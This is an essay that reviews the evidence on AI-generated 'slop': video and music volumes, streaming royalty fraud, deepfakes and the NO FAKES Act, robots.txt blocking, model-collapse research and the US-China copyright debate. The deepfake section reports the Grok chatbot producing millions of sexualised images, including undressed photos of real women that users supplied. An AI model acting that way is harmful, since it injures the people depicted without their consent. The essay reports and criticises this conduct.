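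Figures for AI video mostly measure how many videos are made. *Measured from the feed* reaches its estimate of 6.2 billion videos by adding up numbers that companies have disclosed. Grok Imagine, the generator from Elon Musk's AI company, accounts for 3.8 billion of those videos. The researchers could check only a small part of the total. They recorded 3.3 million public videos on OpenAI's Sora over 54 days in early 2026, shortly before the company shut the service down, and watched a live counter on another company's website for 90 days. They think the true total could be as high as 9.5 billion. Nobody knows how many of these videos their makers posted anywhere, or how many were bad.

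### Half the uploads, hardly any of the listening

Music has the most useful figures, because streaming services can measure both what people upload and what they play. The French service Deezer runs its own AI detector on new tracks. In April 2025 it was receiving about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 18% of uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By January 2026 it was receiving about 60,000 a day, or 39%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. By October the number was nearly 90,000 a day, and AI-generated tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

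Yet AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the rate is typically that high, genuine listening to AI music makes up well under 1% of Deezer's plays. Whether AI slop "dominates" music therefore depends on whether one counts uploads or plays.

The fraud works because many services divide royalties in proportion to plays, a system described in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). A fraudster uploads thousands of songs and has software play each of them a modest number of times, which looks less suspicious than a million plays of one song. His share comes out of the same pool as everyone else's, so musicians can lose money to songs that no one hears. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the main risk is how the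 abundance of AI music changes incentives, rather than the abundance itself, and that seems right.

Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent, and since January 2025 it has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. This may be one reason people play so few of them, although perhaps people just don't want them. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look large and the detector look effective. It told RTL (*90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026) that it filters out 99.9% of AI music, but that figure doesn't show how many human recordings it flags by mistake.

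AI music isn't necessarily bad, either. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% couldn't tell two AI songs from one human recording. "Slop" may be the wrong word for music so hard to distinguish from human work, even if the person who uploaded it is dishonest.

### Deepfakes and false news

The clearest measured harm from deepfakes is sexual. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In the cases that caused the most outrage, users gave Grok a photograph of a real woman and asked it to undress her.

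In those cases, the user supplied the victim's face. Much voice cloning also imitates a short recording that the user supplies. Even if a developer trained an image model only on licensed photographs of people paid to pose, a user could still upload a picture of a classmate. Training material matters more when a user types only a celebrity's name, because the model must already have learned what that person looks like. Leaving celebrities out of the training material would help with that kind of deepfake, but licensing wouldn't necessarily leave them out, because a developer could pay for their pictures and train on those.

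There are good figures on the reach of political misinformation but much weaker ones on its effects. *Dream Machine* (2026), a book about AI and creative work, cites a December 2025 Guardian report on YouTube channels that used AI to make false videos attacking Britain's Labour Party. The videos had 1.2 billion views, but views don't show how many people believed the videos or whether anyone changed their vote.

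Other harms are harder to count. In its *OHCHR Submission artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, reports that communities have told it since 2018 that the misuse of AI undermines their credibility and safety. This is testimony rather than measurement, but a count of fakes would miss this harm, since a government can now dismiss real footage as AI. Hopke says slop is reducing public trust, which may well be true, though distrust predates AI and has many causes.

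A false video about a prime minister is just as false when it is made with a generator trained only on licensed work. Licensing could reduce the harm only by making such videos harder or more expensive to produce.

### What happens when the training is licensed?

Some companies have trained generators on licensed or openly licensed material, so the coalition's claim can be checked against real examples. Adobe trained the first version of its image generator, Firefly, on its own stock-photo library, openly licensed work and images whose copyright had expired. By April 2025, according to Adobe, users had created more than 22 billion images and other items with Firefly. That figure shows that a generator can produce images in enormous quantities without unlicensed training, though it doesn't show how many were slop.

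Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly came from other AI generators, including Midjourney. Contributors had submitted these images to Adobe's library, and Adobe paid the contributors when it used the library for training. A market for training data can therefore give people another reason to produce AI images in bulk. Buyers can refuse such images only if they can recognise them.

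Comma, a language model released in June 2025 by researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI, is a similar case for text. They trained it only on openly licensed and public-domain text, and it performed about as well as some of Meta's models from two years earlier that were trained with similar computing power. It is far behind the best models, but it can probably write well enough to produce filler for a travel website.

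Suno and Udio, two of the AI music generators that Deezer's detector looks for, began signing licences with major record companies in late 2025. The number of AI tracks reaching Deezer each day then rose by about half between January and October 2026. Licensing may still have reduced slop, since Deezer's published totals don't separate licensed generators from unlicensed ones, and Udio's ban on downloads may have kept the number from rising even faster. But a few big licensing deals did not stop the increase while other generators remained available.

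A developer can also prevent many deepfakes by not letting its tools edit photographs of real people or imitate real voices, whether or not it has paid for its training material. Licences might still help in practice by requiring such restrictions, since a record company has a strong commercial reason to insist on them and a developer may have little reason to adopt them on its own.

### Which websites turn AI crawlers away

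Research on robots.txt files provides the strongest evidence for a connection between creators' rights and the quality of information. A website uses this file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, which parts of the site they may visit, but obeying it is voluntary.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones used it to disallow at least one of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly, as only 23% of the reputable sites did this in September 2023.

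The researchers worry that developers could end up with a larger share of false material in their training data. Some misinformation sites may use AI, so a falsehood could pass from a website into a model and then back onto the web. They also cite a 2025 audit in which NewsGuard prompted 11 leading chatbots with known false claims, and 28% of the answers contained false information. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so this isn't the error rate in ordinary use, and the audit doesn't show that training data caused the errors.

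Sites can also block a crawler by refusing to send it the page, and here the difference between reputable and misinformation sites was less clear. When the researchers' software identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block it. But 16.9% of reputable sites appeared to block both of the Anthropic crawlers tested, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites. The researchers didn't check whether real crawlers obey robots.txt, and they couldn't see what developers trained on. Developers also filter what they collect, and can leave out a conspiracy site even if it allows crawling.

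The coalition can reasonably cite this study. Many good publishers are withdrawing their work because they don't want AI companies to take it on the present terms. If developers paid, some publishers would presumably let the crawlers back in, and models would have better training material.

But this differs from the press release's claim. The danger the researchers describe comes from reputable publishers keeping their articles out of training data, so unlicensed training on those articles would make the models better informed. An AI company could cite the same figures to argue for a legal exception that let it ignore robots.txt. The coalition also wants creators to have a right to opt out, and if reputable publishers used that right without signing any deals, the gap would widen. So the study supports signed licensing deals, but it is not evidence that a lack of licences has filled the web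 with falsehoods.

Training may not be the most important route to misinformation. In May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. If a chatbot can't open a newspaper's report on an election, it may rely on a worse source, regardless of its training data.

### The NO FAKES Act

In its March reply in IPWatchdog, the Copyright Alliance insisted that the campaign was about training, "not deepfake abuses". It also wrote that it had taken no formal position on the NO FAKES Act because the bill deals with interests other than copyright. That is a sensible reason, and it also makes it harder to blame deepfakes on copyright infringement.

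Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, lead the bill. It would give every American, not only performers, a new property right in their voice and likeness. People could license that right to a company and act against anyone who made or published a realistic digital copy without permission. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes. The bill therefore targets the third and fourth steps in the chain, publication and distribution. Whether a developer complied would not depend on whether it had paid for the works in its training material.

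Hogg and Garcia fear that the bill would create a "staggeringly broad takedown system". They compare it with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which platforms avoid liability for their users' infringements by removing material when a copyright owner complains. In 2007 Universal used that law against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court later ruled in the case that copyright owners must consider fair use before demanding a removal. Another record label had a Harvard professor's lecture taken down because it included short clips of a band's music.

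Under the NO FAKES Act, a person wouldn't need to own a copyright to complain. A politician could claim that an embarrassing but genuine video was a deepfake, and a cautious platform might remove it rather than investigate. Hogg and Garcia also object to licences lasting up to ten years, which they think would help entertainment companies buy up the rights to people's voices and faces.

The Copyright Alliance replied that anyone can be the target of a deepfake, from parents who hear a cloned voice claiming to be their arrested child to students in fake sexual images. The group called it bizarre for consumer advocates to argue that fewer people should have rights. This is a good answer to the suggestion that only performers need protection, but it doesn't address the worry about takedowns, because giving everyone the right also lets everyone send complaints.

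The sponsors partly addressed that worry in a revised bill, which they introduced on 20 May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's summary, describes a procedure for contesting removals, penalties for knowingly false complaints, and exclusions for non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions. Complainants would also risk those penalties if they failed to consider certain points in good faith, much as the court in the toddler case required copyright owners to consider fair use. These changes should discourage abuse, but a platform would still face a greater risk if it left a deepfake up than if it removed a joke.

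The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, record labels and major technology companies support it, so the coalition and part of the AI industry agree on this issue.

On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but now argued that it might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI images that President Trump shares. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech, and Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill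 there is". Cruz offered to keep working on the bill, and the Senate can still hold an ordinary vote on it.

Congress has already passed a narrower law that Cruz sponsored, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* explains that the law makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires social media companies to remove them when victims complain. The act applies regardless of how the AI developer obtained its training material.

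## Could AI-generated material make future models worse?

Researchers have shown in many small experiments that AI-generated material can make later models worse. The damage is greatest when each new model learns only from the previous model's output. AI companies don't train their models this way, and OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But models could still lose rare facts, words and styles without getting worse on average.

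The coalition uses this danger to connect slop with national decline. In the version of the press release published by Local 802 AFM, the New York musicians' union, the coalition argues that generative AI relies on "a never-ending supply of quality new data". Without it, the coalition says, developers would be left with slop and other synthetic data (material produced by models). There is little evidence so far that creators are producing less work. Even if they were, the coalition would need to show that this causes models to collapse.

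### How a model loses the rare cases

Suppose the heights of adults in a city follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Two numbers describe the curve: the mean and the variance, which measures how widely the heights spread around the mean. A statistician measures 100 people and fits a normal curve to their heights. She then throws the measurements away, draws 100 imaginary heights from her curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process with each new curve.

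If she uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, she calculates the variance as the average squared distance from the mean of her sample. This comes out slightly too low on average, because the sample's own mean sits closer to those particular heights than the true mean does. With n heights in each sample, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) every time, so after k rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance.

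With n = 100, she loses 1% a round. That seems harmless, but after 100 rounds only about 37% of the variance is left.

The very tall and the very short disappear first. In the original city, about one person in 370 was more than three standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) On the curve with 37% of the variance, assuming the mean hasn't moved, only about one imaginary person in 1.4 million is that far from it. The share within one original standard deviation of the mean has risen from 68% to 90%. Someone who checked only people of ordinary height might not notice much wrong.

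Statisticians can correct the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, so that the variance is right on average. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages one, but the rises and falls don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. If many statisticians played the game, a few would end up with enormous variances that kept the overall average steady. With 100 heights per sample, a typical player's variance would fall to a little over a third of its original value after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because every sample adds a new error to the old ones.

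Something similar can happen with words and subjects. If one document in a thousand mentions a particular folk song, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only copied the frequencies in that sample would then never mention the song, and no later model could learn about it from that model's output. A sample of the same size would almost never miss a subject that comes up in one document in ten. Real language models do more than copy frequencies, so they can sometimes produce things that were missing from their training data, but they also make up false information.

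Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. They attribute collapse mainly to the limits of sampling, but also to imperfect training methods and models too simple to capture the data. A single bell curve, for example, is too simple to describe the heights of a mixed group of adults and toddlers well, however many people are measured.

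### The experiment in Nature

The warning about model collapse spread widely after Nature published "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" in July 2024. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They used the resulting synthetic collection, which was as large as the original, to train the next model. They repeated the process for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

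The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is about as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. The text also got stranger, and by the ninth generation the model responded to a passage about the builders of medieval churches by producing a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

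When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, they found "only minor degradation of performance". This result is at least as relevant to the press release as the jackrabbit example, because it suggests that a fairly small amount of human text prevents most of the degradation.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This probably made matters worse, because unusual phrases were less likely to get into the next training set. But they were further training a model that had already learned from human text, which they expected to limit the change. Because of the cost, they didn't train any large model from scratch on its predecessors' output.

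The proofs assume a more extreme case than the experiment. *Author Correction* (2025) clarifies that they apply only when each generation learns entirely from the newest model's output. The researchers recommended that developers preserve access to the original data and keep collecting new material that models hadn't written.

### Keeping the old data

Web pages and books still exist after a developer trains a model on them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of using synthetic data: replacing the previous data with it each round, or adding it to everything collected so far.

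They worked out both cases for linear regression, which predicts a number from a set of inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and age. The first model learns from n houses with real prices. It then makes up a new price for each house, with some random noise, and the next model learns from those. Let d be the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the noise and k the number of rounds. If the made-up prices replace the old ones, the error on real houses is

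error = σ²d / (n − d − 1) × k.

If they accumulate, it is

error = σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

If each round's data replaces the earlier data, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times what it was after the first. If the data accumulates instead, the error is about 1.63 times as large, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times. This is because the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data when a model learns from it. The error is squared, so the noise in that batch adds only 1/i² as much as the noise in the first.

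The team found the same pattern in language models with between 9 million and 125 million internal numbers. They trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size for the next. The error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones. When the team added them to the old ones, it stayed level or fell. Simply using more synthetic stories, without the originals, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. (OpenAI's models wrote the original TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

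Image models did less well. When the team trained a series of them on photographs of faces, adding new images to the old ones greatly slowed the damage, but the error still gradually rose. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories, much as the tall people went missing in the example of heights.

The accumulation experiments are close to the press release's scenario, in which people stop making new work and the world fills with synthetic material. In these experiments, nobody added human work after the first round, and the language models didn't collapse or improve much. Keeping old human work can prevent a disaster, but it doesn't replace the benefit of new human work. In the house-price example, 100 batches of real prices would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its first-round level, whereas adding 99 synthetic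 batches to one real batch raised it by 63%.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when a developer mixes real and synthetic data and keeps making the mixture larger. For a simple regression with plenty of data, they found that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

Here n is the total number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic data differs from the real data. A developer can shrink the first term by collecting more examples. The second term doesn't depend on n, so collecting more examples can't bring the sum below it.

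Suppose a model has 100 inputs, the noise has variance 1, and a tenth of the data is synthetic and poor, with c² = 1. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.02. With a million, it is about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 if all the data were real. The model keeps learning the same mistakes from the synthetic examples, and adding more real ones doesn't fix this as long as a tenth of the data is synthetic.

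Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse and say it can happen when synthetic data makes up as little as 1% of the total. *Context Collapse* (2026), a later survey, gives their figure as 0.1%. The exact number doesn't matter much, because in the formula any fixed share leaves a floor, and a share of 1% leaves one a hundred times lower than a share of 10%. The floor disappears if the synthetic data is as good as the real data. When the team tested small language models on children's stories, synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra training data but did not stop it, though the team expected progress to level off eventually.

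This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' claim that accumulation avoids collapse, though it seems to contradict it. They asked whether the error grows without limit over successive rounds, while the other team asked whether more data continues to reduce it. In both cases the model stays usable, but the developer gains less from each additional example.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of confusion throughout the field. They read 28 papers and counted eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers meant any increase in error, others an error that grows forever, and others a loss of variety or of rare cases. Two teams even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that drew the graph called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it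 as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

After weighing the studies by how closely they matched real training, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a catastrophic failure was unlikely, but that models would lose some rare material. Nobody knew how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-led the accumulation study, so the conclusion isn't independent of it. However, the researchers state their assumptions openly: developers keep old data, filter better over time, and train on larger and larger collections.

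They also calculated how long total collapse, where only a single output remains, would take in a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in its predecessor's output. With as much text as the public web has, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse beginning. This result applies only to total collapse, and a rare dialect could disappear long before then.

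### How much human work is enough?

Much of the newest research is about how much fresh human data a developer needs. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) makes the bell curve example more realistic. In this version, the developer keeps all the old data and adds a new batch each round, partly real and partly synthetic, without knowing which is which.

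If the statistician keeps her earlier data, the expected variance never falls below (1 − 2/n) of the original, where n is the number of real heights in the first batch, even if every later batch is synthetic. With 100 real heights, that is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 rounds if she throws her data away. If any fixed share of each new batch is real, the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one. This also holds if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

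An accurate estimate can still take a long time to reach. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Above half, it improves more slowly as the synthetic share grows. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, and at the recent rate of growth the share would pass half in a little over three years. That date deserves little weight, because a web page isn't a draw from a bell curve and many of those pages are human writing that AI only edited. But it suggests that the problem could become more serious by the end of the decade if developers don't get better at recognising AI text.

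Other researchers are less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data aren't enough and that developers need more than earlier studies implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows an image-generation method remaining stable when 90% of each round's data is fresh, a much more demanding mixture. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed: a little synthetic data did significant harm in some settings, developers could avoid collapse completely in others, and synthetic data helped in a few.

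Some of this disagreement comes from different set-ups. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data the developer keeps and how the training set grows. Definitions of collapse also differ. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the accumulated house prices would count as a collapse after all.

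Xie and Hu write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. That may be true of a model that keeps training on its own output, but a company that notices its new model is worse can keep selling the old one and train again on older data, though it would lose a lot of money and time.

### What developers do with synthetic data now

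Developers often use synthetic data on purpose. A company can have a large "teacher" model write answers and train a smaller, cheaper "student" on them. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for training a language model. The press release treats having only synthetic material as a disaster for a developer, but some researchers now choose to work that way. Their synthetic text presumably still owes a great deal to people, since the models that write it learned from human work.

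Developers can also check synthetic data before they use it. For example, a model might write 100 solutions to a maths problem, and a program might keep only the five that reach the correct answer. Those five are better training material for a new model than the old model's average output. The statistician with the imaginary heights had no such check, so her errors built up.

Checking works well in mathematics and programming, where software can verify that a proof is valid or a program runs. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, and other things changed in the same months, so the timing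 doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause.

No program can check whether a short story is good. A developer could ask people or another model to choose the best stories, but a judge with narrow taste would reject unusual and original work along with bad work. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse. Models are therefore more likely to grow repetitive in fiction, songwriting and illustration than in mathematics. Artists would notice the repetition, but it would have less effect on the abilities that governments compete over.

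Filtering slop out of scraped material is harder than checking a sum. Xie and Hu describe proposals to put watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals, in AI output so that developers can find that output and remove it. This works only if the company whose model produced the text watermarks its output. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, points out that earlier studies of collapse offered no procedure for checking an unlabelled collection for such text. Labelling AI-made content, one of the coalition's founding principles, would help more directly than licences would. Paying for material doesn't guarantee that a person made it, as Adobe discovered when contributors sold AI images to the company.

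### Is slop harming models today?

If slop were already ruining AI models, the damage should be greatest in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies rarely publish how well pretraining is going, but OpenAI did on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), includes measurements going back to GPT-3.5.

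The measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity used in the Nature experiment, and lower is better. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says it has since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for the evaluation group METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

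Anthropic's pretraining has been improving too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own curve, which also falls over time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on OpenAI's figures.

The reasons for OpenAI's acceleration are less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the company was partly catching up, and the recent pace may not last. But even a temporary acceleration would be hard to reconcile with the idea that synthetic material was making its models worse.

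These figures rule out a general collapse so far, but they could miss smaller harms. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own systems, which is weak evidence of how well they predict poetry or local news. Log-perplexity is also an average, so a model's score could improve while the model loses information about a folk song mentioned in only one document in a thousand. Nobody can observe how good the same models would have been without slop on the web. They might have been slightly better, or cheaper to train because developers would have had less to filter.

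So there is good evidence that slop is not causing models to collapse today, but little evidence either way about whether it is harming developers in other ways.

### What it would take for models to collapse

Slop could seriously damage future models if most new training data were synthetic, developers couldn't recognise or improve it, and they no longer had enough older human work. The press release focuses on the supply of new work, but the last condition is the hardest to meet. Even if every novelist stopped writing tomorrow, AI companies would still have the millions of books they have already copied. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, the leading companies collected their data while the web was still mostly human-made.

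The stock of human text is also very large. Schaeffer and colleagues put public text at about 1,000 trillion tokens, citing a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The whole stock would be about 67 times what Llama 3 used. Much of it is surely repetitive or badly written, so the useful part is smaller.

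Developers could still run out of new text. Between the first Llama and the third, Meta increased its training data more than tenfold, and two more increases of that size would take it past the whole stock. Developers would then have to reuse old text, find private material, rely more on synthetic data or get more out of each document. Progress might slow, but companies would still have the text they had already collected.

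AI could meanwhile produce new text much faster than people publish it. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That comes to more than 36 trillion words a year, more than twice the number of tokens in Llama 3's training data. Most of those words presumably stayed in private conversations, but publishing even a small share would change the mix of human and AI text on the web.

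If people did stop making new work, models would probably become out of date before they collapsed. A model trained on everything up to 2026 couldn't learn from that data about an election in 2030, or the slang and music that today's ten-year-olds will create later. Synthetic data wouldn't help, since the models producing it would lack the same information. This is a more plausible version of the coalition's worry. It applies most to journalism and other work that records new facts, and less to a new recording of an old song.

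Shumailov and colleagues described a "first mover advantage" for companies that scraped the web before AI text became common, since their data is cleaner than what later competitors can collect. The spread of AI text could therefore protect the biggest AI companies from new rivals, even as it made everyone's next model harder to train.

### Would AI companies pay for human work anyway?

New human work is valuable to developers even if models never collapse. It contains facts and styles that no existing model has learned, and in Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, fresh real data brings the estimates closer to the truth. Rare material may be especially useful, since models lose it first. Therefore, a company that wants to sell good models for many years has a selfish reason to keep some writers and artists working.

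An AI company that benefits from new journalism may still leave its competitors to pay for it. Suppose a group of local newspapers needs another $20 million a year to stay in business, and its reporting is worth $10 million a year to each of five AI companies. Together the companies would gain $50 million a year, so saving the newspapers would be worth the money. But no single company would spend $20 million for a benefit of $10 million, and if one did pay, the other four could scrape the same articles for nothing. Each company would prefer to wait for the others, and the newspapers might close even though all five wanted them to survive.

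Economists call this free riding. A rule requiring every company to buy a licence could solve it in this example, because each would pay $4 million and receive something worth $10 million. This gives the coalition a better argument than model collapse does. AI companies could benefit from a law that each would oppose on its own, much as fishing companies can benefit from a limit on everyone's catch. Slop creates a similar problem, since the company that sells a text generator keeps all the revenue but suffers only part of the harm from the slop its product adds to the web.

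Owners who can keep other companies out don't face the same problem, though. A publisher with a private archive can sell access to one company and refuse the rest, which gives the buyer an advantage over its rivals. But such deals favour owners with large or exclusive collections, and an illustrator whose pictures are already all over the web has much less to sell.

AI companies also have a free source of new human writing in what their users type to chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that data about people's interactions with language models would become increasingly valuable. If its terms allow training on users' conversations, a developer worried about synthetic text might turn to them before paying for a novel. Those conversations wouldn't replace investigative reporting or a good album, but they weaken the claim that developers must choose between paying artists and training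 on slop.

Finally, the amount a developer would pay for a work may have little to do with what its creator needs to earn. One more novel adds almost nothing to a model that has learned from millions of books, so a company might value it at a few dollars even if the author needs $50,000 to write it. The companies' self-interest could sustain a market for news, expert knowledge and unusual archives, but that market is unlikely to support most of the people who signed the declaration.

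## Would paying for training data cost the United States its lead over China?

Licence fees alone probably wouldn't end the United States' lead. American companies are ahead largely because they have far more computing power, and what they have paid creators so far is small compared with what they spend on computers. Losing access to a large part of the world's writing, or owing damages for every work they have already copied, would be a more serious threat. OpenAI's best-known warning is about losing access rather than the price of a licence.

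### How the argument reached a courtroom

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for a national plan on AI. Responding for OpenAI, its vice-president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote that Chinese developers would surely have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data, and that if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also warned of "copyright arbitrage", in which a democracy restricts training on copyrighted works and its own developers obey, but Chinese developers copy the works anyway, so the country falls behind and its authors gain little protection.

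Lehane compared Chinese developers who can use everything with American developers who have lost fair use. But a company without fair use could still train on works whose copyright has expired, on government documents, and on any work whose owner will sell a licence. How much worse off it would be depends on how much licences cost and how many owners refuse to sell them, and Lehane didn't estimate either.

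Google replied on the same day, and TheWrap's *High Anxiety* reported that Google considered fair use critical to keeping America's lead over China. But in the copyright paragraph of its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google objects to "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners and doesn't mention China, which comes up a page later in a passage on patents. Google thought electricity was the "core constraint" on building more AI infrastructure.

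President Trump made this argument on 23 July 2025, in a speech on the finished plan. According to the transcript in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, he said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book, and that "China's not doing it". Moments later he said that America was already leading China "very substantially". If Chinese developers don't pay and are still well behind, free data can't be deciding the race. But American developers weren't paying for most of their data either, so the lead Trump described doesn't show what would happen if they had to.

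In March 2026 the administration sent Congress its National Policy Framework for AI, a list of recommendations for legislation. The White House (2026) said it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but that Congress should let the courts settle the matter without trying to influence them. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, provided the legislation doesn't decide when a company needs a licence. Senator Blackburn, a Republican, had published her own draft bill two days earlier, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists copyright among the bill's differences from the Framework.

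Lehane had asked the government to watch copyright lawsuits and to weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk". In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group backed by technology companies, asked Trump to have the Justice Department intervene in the class actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). On 1 September 2026 the department told Judge Stein in New York that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use.

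### What the Justice Department argued

A federal statute lets government lawyers give their views in cases where the government isn't a party. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) thinks this was the first time they had done so in a lawsuit over AI training. Complete Music Update's *Donald Trump's DoJ says OpenAI should be able to do whatever it* (2026) pointed out that officials who had wanted the courts to decide were now telling a court what to decide. That criticism is fair, although the Framework had already stated the administration's view, and Stein is free to ignore it.

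The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that legal rules threaten national security if they make it "significantly more difficult" to build an American AI industry. It reasons that AI can help analyse intelligence, improve drones and recommend targets, and that America's adversaries want it for the same purposes. The statement never names China, referring only to "foreign adversaries" and to countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. It also doesn't estimate how much harder licensing would make it to build that industry, though the argument depends on this.

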